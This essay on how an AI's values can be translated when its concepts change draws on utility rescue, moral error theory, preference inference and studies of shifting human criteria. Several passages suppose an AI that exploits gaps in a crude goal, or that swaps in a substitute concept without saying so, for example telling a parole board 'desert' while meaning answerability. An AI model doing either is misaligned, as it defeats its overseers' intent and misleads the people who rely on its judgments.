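An even smaller example shows how much can depend on the translation. A greenhouse controller recognises two states, warm with utility 1 and cold with utility 0. After its owner fits a better thermometer, the controller builds a new model with four states. The third column multiplies each new state's weight on *warm* by 1 and its weight on *cold* by 0. The last column instead gives each new state the utility of the old state it most resembles.

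| New state | Weight on *warm* | Utility by weight | Utility of closest old state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 °C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 to 20 °C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 to 15 °C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Below 5 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a winter night the controller has two options. Gentle heating will certainly keep the greenhouse at 17 °C. Full heating has a 95 percent chance of taking it above 20 °C and a 5 percent chance of blowing the fuse, after which the temperature falls below 5 °C and the seedlings die. With the utilities in the third column, gentle heating has an expected utility of 0.9 and full heating 0.95, so the controller chooses full heating. With the utilities in the last column, gentle heating has an expected utility of 1, so the controller chooses it instead.

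Both translations agree with the old utilities wherever the match is exact, so the old goal gives no reason to prefer either one. The weight of 0.9 measures how similar the controller's predictions are in the new state and the old warm one. Using it as a utility assumes that 17 °C is nine-tenths as good for seedlings, without giving the owner a chance to object. The owner could fix this by saying what each of the four states is worth, but the translation was supposed to make such new judgments unnecessary.

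### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defends the principle that when something you value turns out to be made of something else, you should by default value that other thing in the same way.

The article imagines that people value warmth for its own sake, then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They might despair, concluding that only particles exist and heat does not. Or they might conclude that heat is real and is this motion, and make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they think of fast particles. Physics doesn't settle which reaction is right. The claim that "there is really no such thing as heat", though phrased as a scientific finding, is partly a recommendation to stop caring about heat unless it is a basic ingredient of the universe. The article considers this demand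 unreasonable, since people had no right to expect the universe's lowest level to match the picture they were born with.

The article then compares three agents:

- The confused agent cares about warmth, has learned about particles, doesn't know how to fit the two together, and wants to resolve the tension.
- The second agent has erased the value. It doesn't care about warmth and doesn't want to.
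- The third agent has rebound the value. It feels about moving particles as the confused agent feels about warmth.

The second and third agents are both consistent, and neither has any reason of its own to become the other. So the confused agent can't choose between them just by trying to be coherent. The article admits this and appeals instead to the confused agent's intuition that it isn't sensible to end up caring about nothing.

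That is a fair appeal to make to people, because someone who decides that warmth is worthless will still enjoy sitting by a fire and may change their mind. But the diamond maximizer is already like the second agent. It is consistent, places no value on diamonds made of protons, and has no leftover feelings that someone could appeal to. Its designers would have to build in a rule for rebinding before the discovery. De Blanc suggested that programmers do this by translating the utility function into every possible ontology before they switch the agent on.

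### When one old concept becomes several

Heat is an easy case because the motion of particles explains nearly everything people believed about it. A rescue is more complicated if people had valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. After learning that the two are different, they might value each separately, or decide that they never cared about chili in the same way.

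*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that ontology identification is many problems of different difficulty. One group involves changes in a model's level of detail. In the simplest of these, an old kind of thing reduces to a new one, as heat does. In others, several different things can play the old role, or the two models are incommensurable, meaning roughly that they have no common measure.

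The stakes are much higher for the concept *person*. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Suppose an AI's model describes minds as collections of brain regions and abilities, so the AI must rebind *person* to some combination of these. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, with a smaller frontal cortex. They can plan a means to an end, but they lack recursive language, which can put one sentence inside another. Chimpanzees count for nothing as persons if the rebinding rule requires recursive language, but they count for something if it adds up abilities. People could agree on all the facts about chimpanzees and still disagree about the rule. Whoever writes the rule therefore decides how much chimpanzees matter, and may do so without having thought about them.

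This makes it doubtful that an AI could learn to rebind every concept from facts alone. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, an Alignment Forum discussion, raises a puzzle about a program that learns to find human concepts in an AI's model from a limited set of people's answers to factual questions. If finding those concepts requires an understanding of human values, it is unclear where the information about those values came from. One reply is that it came from assuming there is a true boundary for the program to learn. That assumption is reasonable for gold, but for *person* it takes for granted that the question about chimpanzees already has an answer.

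### How far back to go

People can rescue a value without rescuing every theory about it. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, and that this fluid made warm things good. When the theory fails, they can go back to the feelings they had before it and rebind those to the new picture of the world, instead of looking for the nearest thing to caloric, which might be electricity. The people whose morality rested on their ancestors' ghosts could do the same.

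But it isn't clear how far back an AI should go. Historically, belief in equal rights owes something to the Christian belief that God created human souls equal. An AI that discarded every moral belief with a factual mistake in its history might, if Christianity is mistaken, discard that one as well. Arbital considers three policies: keep people's explicit moral theories unless that would take an enormous stretch, be suspicious of those that rest on fragile reasoning, or keep only the feelings that came before any theory. It leaves the choice open. (The question arises within extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more.)

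The forum owner could face the same choice. Perhaps they exempted criticism of sellers from the rule against harassment because they believed every seller was a large company. If the AI discovers that most sellers are pensioners with a greenhouse, the original reason no longer holds. But the owner may have since found a better reason for the exemption, such as warning buyers, and an AI that considered only the original reason would remove it anyway.

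### Abolishing, pretending and substituting

Philosophers have compared alternatives to rescue most fully in the debate about moral error theory. Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie hold that moral judgments attribute moral properties to things, but that nothing has such properties, so no moral judgment is true. They still have to decide what to do with moral words. Lutz (2014), in *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*, imagines an error theorist whose friend sees a news report about a serial killer and says how awful it is. The error theorist wants to agree, then remembers that he thinks nothing is awful in the sense his friend means.

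In *Which answers to the now what question collapse into abolitionism (if any)?*, Kalf (2023) counts five answers to that question, each of which keeps, abandons or revises morality.

- Jonas Olson would keep moral beliefs in everyday life and remember that they are false when doing philosophy. Lutz objects that this means believing and disbelieving the same thing, which is irrational and may be impossible.
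- Abolitionists such as Richard Garner would drop moral talk, as chemists dropped talk of phlogiston. Lutz replies that people didn't adopt morality as a scientific theory and may be unable to give it up, and that without it they would lose a useful check on their own behavior.
- Richard Joyce would treat morality as a fiction and play along, like a fan touring Sherlock Holmes's London. Lutz points out that no sane fan runs to Baker Street to warn Holmes about Moriarty. If the fiction really stops someone from stealing, they are acting on a story as though it were true.
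- Lutz would substitute another concept. An error theorist could replace the belief that murder is wrong with the belief that they disapprove of murder, and go on using the word "wrong".
- Others would use moral words only to express emotions or similar attitudes.

To find a substitute, Lutz divides what people believe about a thing into negotiable and non-negotiable parts. For example, an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being who created the universe would still be God even if it had never given Moses any commandments, but not if it weren't good. When nothing satisfies all the non-negotiable parts, Lutz suggests removing the part that fails and using what is left, the "salvaged concept".

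A rescue assumes that people will give up the part of their concept that turns out to be false. The concept of heat survived the discovery of particles because people didn't insist that heat be a basic ingredient of the universe. If people do insist on the false part, an AI that applies the old word to something else is substituting a new concept. Most people have never settled which of their beliefs about fairness or harassment they would give up, so an AI will often be unable to tell whether it is rescuing their concept or replacing it.

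François Jaquet argues that most forms of substitution are just abolition, because the replacement judgments are no longer moral judgments. Kalf replies that abolitionists want to stop moralizing because they think it inflames disputes and makes compromise harder. On Kalf's view, they have to avoid the replacements too, because listeners would take them for ordinary moral judgments. If Kalf is right about the listeners, an AI that substitutes a concept without saying so will mislead people, for example by calling harassment₂ "harassment". Lutz concedes that this kind of substitution is somewhat deceptive, though the deception may not matter much between friends who both abhor a murderer.

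### Moral responsibility

Moral responsibility shows how these options work for a concept that people act on every day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains that skeptics reject basic desert, the idea that a wrongdoer deserves blame just for having knowingly done wrong, whether or not the blame does any good. They reject it mainly because they think people's actions ultimately result from factors beyond their control. But they can accept other kinds of responsibility: an action can reflect who someone is (attributability), others can demand reasons for it and ask for an apology or reform (answerability), and someone can take charge of a task, such as organizing a conference.

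Suppose a parole board asks an AI whether to release a seventy-year-old man who murdered someone thirty years ago, and tells it to give proper weight to how responsible he is. He has apologized, and he is too ill to be dangerous. The board believes in basic desert, but the AI has concluded that skeptics about basic desert are right.

| Response | What the AI does with *responsible* | What it recommends |
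|---|---|---|
| Erase the value | Gives responsibility no weight | Release, because detention no longer protects anyone |
| Rebind the value | Attaches it to what survives, mainly answerability | Release, because he has answered for what he did |
| Keep the concept as a fiction | Reasons as if he could deserve punishment | Detention, if the crime would deserve it |
| Substitute another concept | Tells the board that it is considering protection, reconciliation and moral improvement in place of desert | Release, unless the board rejects the substitute |

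Three of the responses lead to release, but for different reasons. If the man were just as ill but mocked his victim's family, an AI that had erased the value would still release him, while one that had rebound the value to answerability might not. Rebinding and substitution differ mostly in what the board finds out. If the board asked about desert and the AI gave a judgment about answerability but still called it "desert", the board would have changed its policy on punishment without knowing it. The AI would also have taken a side in an open dispute, since many philosophers reject skepticism.

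Philosophers disagree in the same way about free will. Shaun Nichols thinks that if people are wrong about what free will is, whether it still exists depends on how the term gets its reference. People went on believing in whales after learning that they aren't fish, but stopped believing in witches and phlogiston when their ideas about them turned out to be wrong. Nichols adds that speakers switch between conventions for reference, so "free will doesn't exist" can be true in one context and "free will isn't what we thought" in another.

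Caruso (2015), in *Free Will Eliminativism*, argues that we should eliminate free will on either convention. Nobody could point at free will as they could at a whale, so the term probably got its reference partly from people's experience of acting freely. Caruso thinks that people experience their choices as undetermined, and that this experience is probably an illusion. Eliminating free will on that basis seems weakly supported, because people also identified heat by a feeling that is nothing like moving particles, and heat exists. By the same reasoning, "free will" might refer to whatever ability normally produces the feeling of freedom, even if the feeling misrepresents that ability. An AI acting on the term would therefore need to know more than how it was introduced.

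### Valuing propositions instead of worlds

The diamond maximizer gets into trouble because its utilities attach to complete descriptions of the world, written in terms of the world's smallest parts. In the 1960s Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a framework that doesn't need such descriptions. An agent places its utilities directly on the propositions it can consider, such as "there is a diamond on the table", which are also the things it has beliefs about. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, sets up utility in the same way. If X and Y can't both be true, Jeffrey's rule is:

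U(X or Y) = [P(X) × U(X) + P(Y) × U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

The utility of a less specific proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The agent never has to reach a most specific level.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* recommends the Jeffrey–Bolker framework over Leonard Savage's older one, which keeps acts separate from states of the world. In Savage's framework, an agent has no beliefs about what it will do, and it must rank even acts it thinks impossible, such as one that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. A Jeffrey–Bolker agent can have beliefs about its own choices and doesn't have to rank anything it considers impossible.

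This avoids the ontological crisis as de Blanc described it. When a Jeffrey–Bolker agent learns about protons, it can add propositions about protons and keep both the proposition "there is a diamond on the table" and its utility. It doesn't need to derive the diamond's value from facts about particles.

But the problem of in-between cases recurs in another form. Suppose "the greenhouse is warm" has utility 1, and the agent learns to divide it into "above 20 °C" (probability 0.25) and "15 to 20 °C" (probability 0.75). For the original utility to stay the same, the new utilities u₁ and u₂ must satisfy 0.25u₁ + 0.75u₂ = 1. Utilities of 1 and 1 do this, but so do 0.4 and 1.2, or 4 and 0. The rule fixes only the weighted average, so it doesn't determine the utility of each case. It also isn't obvious that the original utility should stay the same, since learning what warmth consists of might be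 a good reason to care about it less.

The same difficulty exists for beliefs. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether the usual advice to leave alone any belief that new information doesn't directly affect also applies to someone who meets an idea they had never considered. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the view that such a person refines possibilities they already had and becomes better at telling them apart. On this view, even nuclear physics could fall under an earlier thought like "or the world is some other way". An agent that had assigned a utility to that thought would have something to divide up, but a single number for everything it had failed to imagine would give it little guidance.

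### Translating between people and current models

Current AI systems learn their own representations of the world, so translating between those and human concepts is already a practical problem. Natural latents guarantee a translation only for concepts that meet two strict conditions, and other researchers are working on cases without that guarantee.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from the problem that people may misjudge what an AI has done. In an earlier experiment, evaluators watching a video approved of a robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. An AI that knew the evaluators believed the hand was grasping the ball could interpret their approval as approval of grasping, rather than of placing the hand in front of the ball.

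Lang and Forré assume that a person judges behavior by certain features, and that the behavior's value is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by how much the person likes it. The AI's model can represent the person's values even if nobody has listed the person's features, as long as a linear translation turns the AI's features into the person's and also fits what the person believes about each thing they see. If the feedback also leaves no ambiguity, the AI can infer those values.

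In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. The ratings fit the person's real values and a set of values that rewards security holes equally well. If the person also rates a fifth piece and notices the hole in it, the ambiguity disappears, even though they still miss the first hole. This works only if the AI knows what the person believed about each piece. The proposal is still theoretical, but Lang and Forré note that sparse autoencoders, which turn a language model's internal activity into features people can recognize, resemble the linear translations it needs.

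The method can correct a person's mistakes about what happened, but not a gap in their concept. As in de Blanc's method, the AI translates its own model into the older one and takes the values from there. Suppose the forum owner judges posts by insults, threats and repeated messages from one sender, and the AI also has a feature for coordination between senders. If the translation doesn't use that feature to reconstruct the owner's three features, the AI will infer that the owner doesn't care about coordination. It will then treat sixty coordinated questions like sixty unrelated ones, which follows the owner's concept even though the owner distrusts it.

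The data and the model may also allow several sound translations, and *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that something else then has to select one. A LessWrong post, *mesatranslation and metatranslation*, distinguishes two kinds of failure. Some arise because the goal is cruder than human concepts, so a powerful AI can find and exploit gaps in the goal. Others arise because the AI's concepts go beyond human ones. The forum owner could have both problems if they used a simple harassment classifier to train an AI that notices patterns no moderator has thought of.

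*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people and machines each have concepts the other lacks, so both need new words. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) tests the idea by adding a new word to a language model. The researchers train only the word's numerical representation, using examples of a concept such as one-sentence answers. People can then use the word in instructions to ask for that concept.

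A new word lets the AI point out a pattern without changing the meaning of an old word. It could show the forum owner several coordinated crowds, call them "pile-ons", and ask how much the owner minds them. The owner might not know, but they would see that there was something to decide. They wouldn't see this if the AI had instead given coordination a weight of 0.2 in the concept of *harassment*.

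## Experiments on how people's concepts shift in use

People often work out what they mean by a word while applying it. For example, if an AI shows the forum owner several pile-ons and asks how much each one bothers them, the owner may not be able to answer until they have ruled on a few. Researchers have studied this by having people judge the same things twice, or by watching them write rules as they judge. An AI that learns from people's verdicts may struggle to tell whether a changed verdict is a correction, a slip or a new mistake.

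### Labelling the same pages twice

People who train a classifier usually have to label examples by hand, for instance by marking which web pages are about travel. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, found that labellers' idea of the category can change as they work, and called this concept evolution. In a later talk, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016) described nine machine-learning experts who labelled the same 200 pages in two sessions four weeks apart. On average they gave 81.7 percent of the pages the same label both times, so about 37 pages changed. The change was statistically significant for six of the nine.

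The significance test is a test of symmetry, which checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other. With two labels, let b be the number of pages that went from "yes" to "no" and c the number that went from "no" to "yes". The test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 percent level. An expert who changed 22 pages one way and 15 the other would score 1.3, which random slips could easily produce. An expert who changed 25 one way and 12 the other would score 4.6. So six of the experts had probably become stricter or looser about the category, though the test can't show whether that made their labels better.

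Kulesza and colleagues also designed a way of labelling that leaves room for such changes. In ordinary labelling, a person sorts pages into two piles, such as "cat" and "not cat", and may not remember a week later what they did with the lions. Structured labelling works like this:

1. The labeller puts each page under one of the main labels, but into a smaller group within it, such as lions or cat posters.
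2. They give the group a name, which later reminds them what they decided.
3. They add similar pages to the same group as they find them.
4. If they change their mind about lions, they move the whole group to the other label. They can also merge groups or split them.

An assisted version also recommends a group for each new page and shows the labeller similar pages. People who used structured labelling revised their labels more often than people who sorted pages into two piles, but their final labels were more consistent. This makes sense because moving a group updates its old labels to match the new decision. Amershi also reports that people preferred the method.

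Greater consistency doesn't show that people ended up with better concepts, since someone who calls every lion a cat is perfectly consistent. The main benefit of a group named "crowds" would be that the forum owner could still see that a question is undecided and which posts depend on the answer.

*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) extended the idea to labeling jobs shared by many paid workers. Writing complete instructions is often too much work, even when the category seems simple, and workers then interpret the gaps differently. The usual remedy, screening out inconsistent workers, can punish honest ones. *Revolt* instead uses the workers' disagreements to find the ambiguous parts of the concept and groups the affected items, so that whoever ordered the labels can decide about each group afterwards.

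### Criteria that depend on the examples

Ten years after the study of web pages, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found the same shift among people who check the output of language models. For *Who Validates the Validators?*, they watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for good output, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and searches for automatic checks that agree with those marks. In the task provided, a language model had to pick out the named entities, such as companies, in 100 tweets.

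The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered many of their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and describe two forms. Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. The same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most were. Another reconsidered hashtags because some outputs contained "#Nike" and others "Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this person said.

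The hashtags look like an ordinary gap in the old criterion. The practitioner had never considered them, and the criterion didn't settle whether "Nike" was acceptable. The change to the proper-noun rule is more worrying. Perhaps the practitioners realized that their rule was stricter than the job required, but they may have just gotten used to a model that made mistakes. Shankar and colleagues describe people reinterpreting criteria to better fit the model's behavior. If that is right, a person who tested a better model would have formed a stricter idea of a good output.

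One of the two also twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to match their earlier grades. An AI that learned from those grades would have missed the change of mind.

The sessions lasted between 45 and 75 minutes, so the criteria might have settled if people had had longer. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because people were adapting their criteria to the outputs they happened to see, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to courts refining legal standards as new cases come in, and to teachers revising a marking scheme halfway through a pile of essays. Their conjecture is plausible, but a single-session study of nine people can't establish it.

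In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues describe the psychologist Susan Carey's theory that children first learn many words as placeholders, which gain their meaning gradually, mainly through analogy. On that theory, using a word before its concept is finished is a normal way to acquire the concept. An adult who starts grading with a rough idea of a good answer may be doing much the same thing, which is a reason not to treat the rough start as a failure of preparation.

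Later work has mostly accepted criteria drift and tried to accommodate it. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people refine a language model's scores for essays, products, job applicants or patients in an emergency. The participants had experience with automated evaluation, but they too discovered their criteria a few at a time. One wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" Another complained that the same prompt had produced a different spread of scores the second time. So when scores change, a person may not know whether the cause is their own concept, their wording or the model.

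Chopra and colleagues built a system called Attune, which compares records in pairs and derives scoring criteria from the comparisons, so users don't have to list criteria at the start. Users can also score some records themselves and track how often the system agrees with them. But these scores reflect the user's concept at the time of scoring. If the concept later changes, measured accuracy could fall even when the system is applying the new concept well.

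Two other systems start from the assumption that the definition will change. *Agile Deliberation* (2025) helps people define categories of images, and its instructions to a language model describe the concept's owner as "still actively working on the definition". *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) addresses what to do with old labels after a revision. It separates the records that a program can relabel from the new definition alone from those that need a person's judgment. If the forum owner lowered the limit on unanswered messages from five to four, a program could recheck the whole archive overnight. If they added a rule against "organised pressure", someone would have to read the doubtful posts. (How such tools should divide the work of revision between people and AI is a separate question.)

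### The same research idea, three weeks later

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured how much scientists' verdicts vary when nothing else changes, which none of these studies of criteria drift did. Developers of AI systems that propose research ideas commonly collect one round of ratings from scientists and treat it as a fixed standard. To test this assumption, Zhang and colleagues had 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University rate ideas in two waves, a median of 23 days apart.

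In each wave, each participant rated six ideas from an AI system built on GPT-4o and one control idea from a recent paper in their field, rewritten in the same format as the AI's ideas. Participants didn't know that the control would appear in both waves. They scored every idea on eight criteria, including originality, clarity and how easy it would be to carry out, and gave it an overall mark from 0 to 10. The 63 participants gave 7,938 ratings across the two waves.

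Participants agreed only moderately with their own earlier marks. The intraclass correlation for the control idea was 0.586, on a scale where 1 means everyone repeated their mark exactly. Because each participant rated the control only once per wave, this figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.348 to 0.759. Removing outliers raised it to between 0.67 and 0.74. Agreement on individual criteria ranged from 0.28 for clarity to 0.63 for social acceptability, on a similar scale.

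The control's average overall mark rose by 0.44 points, but the shift was not statistically significant (P = 0.121, confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). Zhang and colleagues tried eight ways of handling outliers, and the shift was significant under only one.

They also estimated how much each criterion contributed to the overall mark. Applicability and clarity counted most, and it hardly mattered how far an idea broke with existing ways of thinking. None of these weights changed significantly between the waves.

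The study then tested how learning from the first wave changes an AI. The system had generated 100 ideas for each participant, and an automated evaluator had chosen six of them for the first wave using weights that Zhang and colleagues set by hand. They adjusted the evaluator to match the first-wave ratings of 41 faculty members and used it to choose six ideas from the same 100 for the second wave. On average, 2.78 of these six had appeared in the first wave.

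The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the score for the control idea, which was unchanged, rose by 0.44 points. Zhang and colleagues subtracted each participant's change on the control from their change on the AI's ideas. This left a difference of −0.16 points, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. When they left out the ideas that appeared in both waves, a raw gain of 0.57 points shrank to 0.12, which was also not significant.

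This is a useful warning against trusting the raw gain, but it isn't good evidence that the tuning failed. The corrected estimate is closer to zero than to 0.29, but its interval includes both, so the data don't rule out a real improvement of that size. The correction also relies on one idea per person, and rereading that idea might make it in particular seem clearer. In addition, 42 of the 63 participants were not faculty members, so their ratings played no part in the tuning. If the new selection didn't suit them, the evaluator may never have matched their standards.

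### Revision, noise or both

Most of the variation in the Duke study looks like noise. The change in an individual's mark for the control had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, five times the average shift of 0.44. A single participant's mark would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed. With this much noise, a study would need around 200 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the average shift.

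There is little sign that the scientists revised their idea of good research. If they had, the weights of the criteria would probably have changed, and people with a longer gap between waves might have shifted further, but neither effect was detectable. In a separate group of 24 people who saw the same seven ideas in both waves, the average rise was 0.13 points and was not significant.

But the analysis of the weights could have missed some revisions, because it estimated one set of weights for the whole group. If ten scientists came to care more about originality and ten others came to care less, the average weight would not change. The average mark may also have risen slightly because people became more lenient. So the study clearly shows noise and possibly a small shift in leniency, but no evidence that people changed their criteria. The word "drifts" in its title is stronger than this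 evidence supports. The nine experts who labelled web pages are better evidence of a real shift, because most of them changed more labels in one direction than in the other.

An AI should treat random variation in a person's rulings differently from a change of mind. Suppose the forum owner removed six out of ten borderline posts last year and three out of ten similar posts this year. If the difference is noise, the AI should pool the rulings and estimate that the owner would remove 45 percent of such posts. If the owner has changed their mind, it should ignore last year's rulings and estimate 30 percent. The AI could get some idea of which is right by putting old posts back into the owner's queue, much as Zhang and colleagues repeated the control idea. It might learn a good deal from fifty repeated posts, though almost nothing from one.

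### When the clear cases become rare

People's concepts can also shift systematically without anyone intending to revise them. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a long series of dots that ranged from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. At first about half of the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some participants, the researchers then reduced this share to about 6 percent, and those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

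The effect persisted when the researchers warned people about it, and even when they paid people to be consistent. It reversed when blue dots became more common. The researchers found the same pattern with less trivial concepts. When threatening faces became rare, people started to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they started to reject harmless ones.

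Something similar could easily happen on the forum. In a bad month the owner deals with threats and hardly notices sarcasm. After a few quiet months, the worst post of the day is a sarcastic remark about somebody's compost, and the owner may remove it as harassment. If someone asked, they would probably say that they had always had the same standard. (What happens when an AI's own removals make the bad posts rare is a separate problem.)

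Widening a concept like this was a mistake in the case of the dots, because the colours hadn't changed and the participants were trying to apply a constant standard. A radiologist who started seeing tumours in healthy lungs on a quiet night would be making the same mistake. But widening can be right when a concept is meant to be comparative. Chopra and colleagues point out that how soon a patient should get treatment depends on who else is waiting, so a nurse is right to treat a sprained wrist as more urgent on a quiet night than after a bus crash.

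*Harassment* could be either kind of concept. A forum that has got rid of threats might reasonably start to expect more of its members. But that is for the owner to decide, and in the experiments people's standards shifted without any such decision. An AI that sees only the rulings can't tell whether the community has raised its standards or the owner has drifted from them without noticing.

### How to tell improvement from drift

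A study that combined the methods of the experiments above could separate these explanations better than any of them did alone. Suppose 40 forum moderators each rule on the same 200 posts. The next day they rule again on 50 of the posts, which measures noise. For the following eight weeks, a random half of the moderators work through a feed with many vicious posts, and the other half through a feed with very few. Then everyone rules on the original 200 again. Finally, the researchers tell each moderator what seems to have caused their changes and ask which of the new rulings they stand by.

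| What is going on | Next-day repeat | The two feeds | After learning the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | About as many changes as after eight weeks | No difference on average | Moderators have no reason to prefer either ruling |
| Drift caused by the feed | Few changes | The group with the mild feed becomes stricter | Moderators mostly withdraw the new rulings |
| Improvement | Few changes | Both groups tend towards the same new rulings | Moderators keep the new rulings and can explain them |

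Asking people about the cause matters because asking only which ruling they prefer would be nearly useless. People usually prefer whatever they think now, however they came to think it. A moderator who learns they removed a post only because the week had been quiet has a reason to restore it, but one who changed their mind after seeing a pile-on drive a seller away does not.

Even then, the two groups might converge on a shared mistake, or thoughtful moderators might improve the concept in different directions, as mathematicians did with *polyhedron*. The study would be more convincing if it also used a standard that the moderators had accepted beforehand, such as how many members leave because of other members' messages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their work. They measured how highly scientists rated the ideas, but have not yet found out whether the highly rated ones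 lead to better research.

### Inferring the concept behind an action

An AI may learn from people's actions as well as from the kind of verdicts discussed so far, and it can then easily mistake a gap in someone's concept for a preference. For example, someone may stand in a bike lane without realising it is one. An observer who assumes they do realise might conclude that they want a cyclist to run into them. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane and colleagues worked out mathematically how to avoid this mistake.

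They start from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone values from a record of their actions. Let ζ be the path a person takes, and let R be a reward function, which gives a number for how much they value each outcome. By Bayes' rule:

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) × P(R) / P(ζ)

To calculate P(ζ | R), the standard method multiplies together the probabilities of the person's steps. It assumes that they are pursuing R and planning with T, a correct account of what each action leads to. But people simplify. Rane and colleagues therefore add T̃, the person's own simplified picture of the task, which they call a construal, and infer both unknowns at once:

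P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

Each step now has the probability that a person who pursues R and believes T̃ would take it. If T̃ contains no bike lane, standing in one no longer suggests that the person wants to be hit.

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much worse an AI can do on the real task if it ignores the person's construal. The limit is proportional to the largest difference between T and T̃ for any one action, to the size of the largest reward, and to γ / (1 − γ)², where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The γ factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so ignoring someone's construal can do far more damage when they are planning far ahead. This is a worst case, and the usual loss may be much smaller.

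The main example uses three mazes that represent a city. Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The buildings are blue blocks, and some contain a lighter square, or notch, marking an unlocked door she can walk through. In two of the mazes, the bakery is in a courtyard reachable only through a notch. If Alice hasn't noticed the notches, she goes to the bakery once and to the restaurant twice. From these choices, the standard method infers with great confidence that she prefers fast food. The joint method correctly infers that she prefers the bakery and doesn't know about the doors.

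Rane and colleagues then showed replays of these paths to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred and whether the walker knew about the notches. In the hard case, where the walker wanted the enclosed goal but hadn't noticed the notches, 70 percent correctly identified the preference. In the other three cases, 98 or 99 percent did. People's judgments about preferences correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and at 0.757 with the standard method's.

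The correlations are less impressive than they look because each rests on just four cases. Rane and colleagues also told participants beforehand that some walkers might not notice the notches, and that everyone would choose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it. So the experiment shows that people can reason about someone else's construal when they know it matters, but it is less clear whether they would think of it unprompted. Even with this help, 30 percent got the hard case wrong.

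### A worked example

The same calculation applies to the forum. Suppose the owner has left up two civil posts that each sent a crowd after a seller, and removed one post in which a lone member abused a seller. An AI that has seen these rulings uses them to estimate whether the owner cares about protecting sellers, and whether the owner judges messages one at a time and so overlooks crowds. Before taking the rulings into account, it gives each of the four combinations of answers a probability of 0.25.

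The third and fourth columns below show how likely each kind of owner is to make these rulings. The weight is the probability of all three rulings together, and the last column is each weight divided by the total, 1.062.

| Cares about sellers? | Notices crowds? | Chance of leaving up a crowd post | Chance of removing lone abuse | Weight | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.009 | 1% |
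| Yes | No | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9² × 0.9 = 0.729 | 69% |
| No | Yes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9² × 0.2 = 0.162 | 15% |
| No | No | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9² × 0.2 = 0.162 | 15% |

The AI puts the probability that the owner cares about sellers at about 70 percent. An AI that assumed the owner notices crowds would use only the first and third rows. It would put the probability at 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.162), or about 5 percent, and might stop protecting sellers.

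An AI has to model a faulty concept to read its holder's behavior correctly, but it doesn't have to act on that concept. Once an assistant works out that Alice prefers the bakery and doesn't know about the unlocked door, it should tell her about the door rather than send her to the fast-food restaurant because she usually goes there. Similarly, the AI on the forum can use the owner's habit of judging messages one at a time to explain past rulings, and still point out the next crowd.

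The comparison fails in one respect. The maze has a correct map, T, and Alice's picture is wrong wherever it differs from T. The forum has facts too, such as how many people wrote to the seller, but no correct map of which posts are harassment. Perhaps the owner noticed both crowds and thought that sixty polite questions were fair. The joint method can infer that the owner's concept leaves out crowds, but not whether it should include them.

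The method also depends on the AI's starting assumptions. If the AI had initially assumed only a 5 percent chance that the owner overlooks crowds, the same three rulings would have led it to put the probability that the owner cares about sellers at 22 percent instead of 70 percent. An AI that too readily suspects a faulty concept can explain away almost anything a person does, including deliberate choices. In the maze, Rane and colleagues knew in advance that notches were the only thing a walker might miss, and they acknowledge that in real settings there are countless more things a person might miss.

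On the forum, the AI can often ask the owner directly, "Did you notice that these messages came from sixty different people?" The owner can probably answer this question about the past, even if they don't yet know whether a crowd can harass someone.

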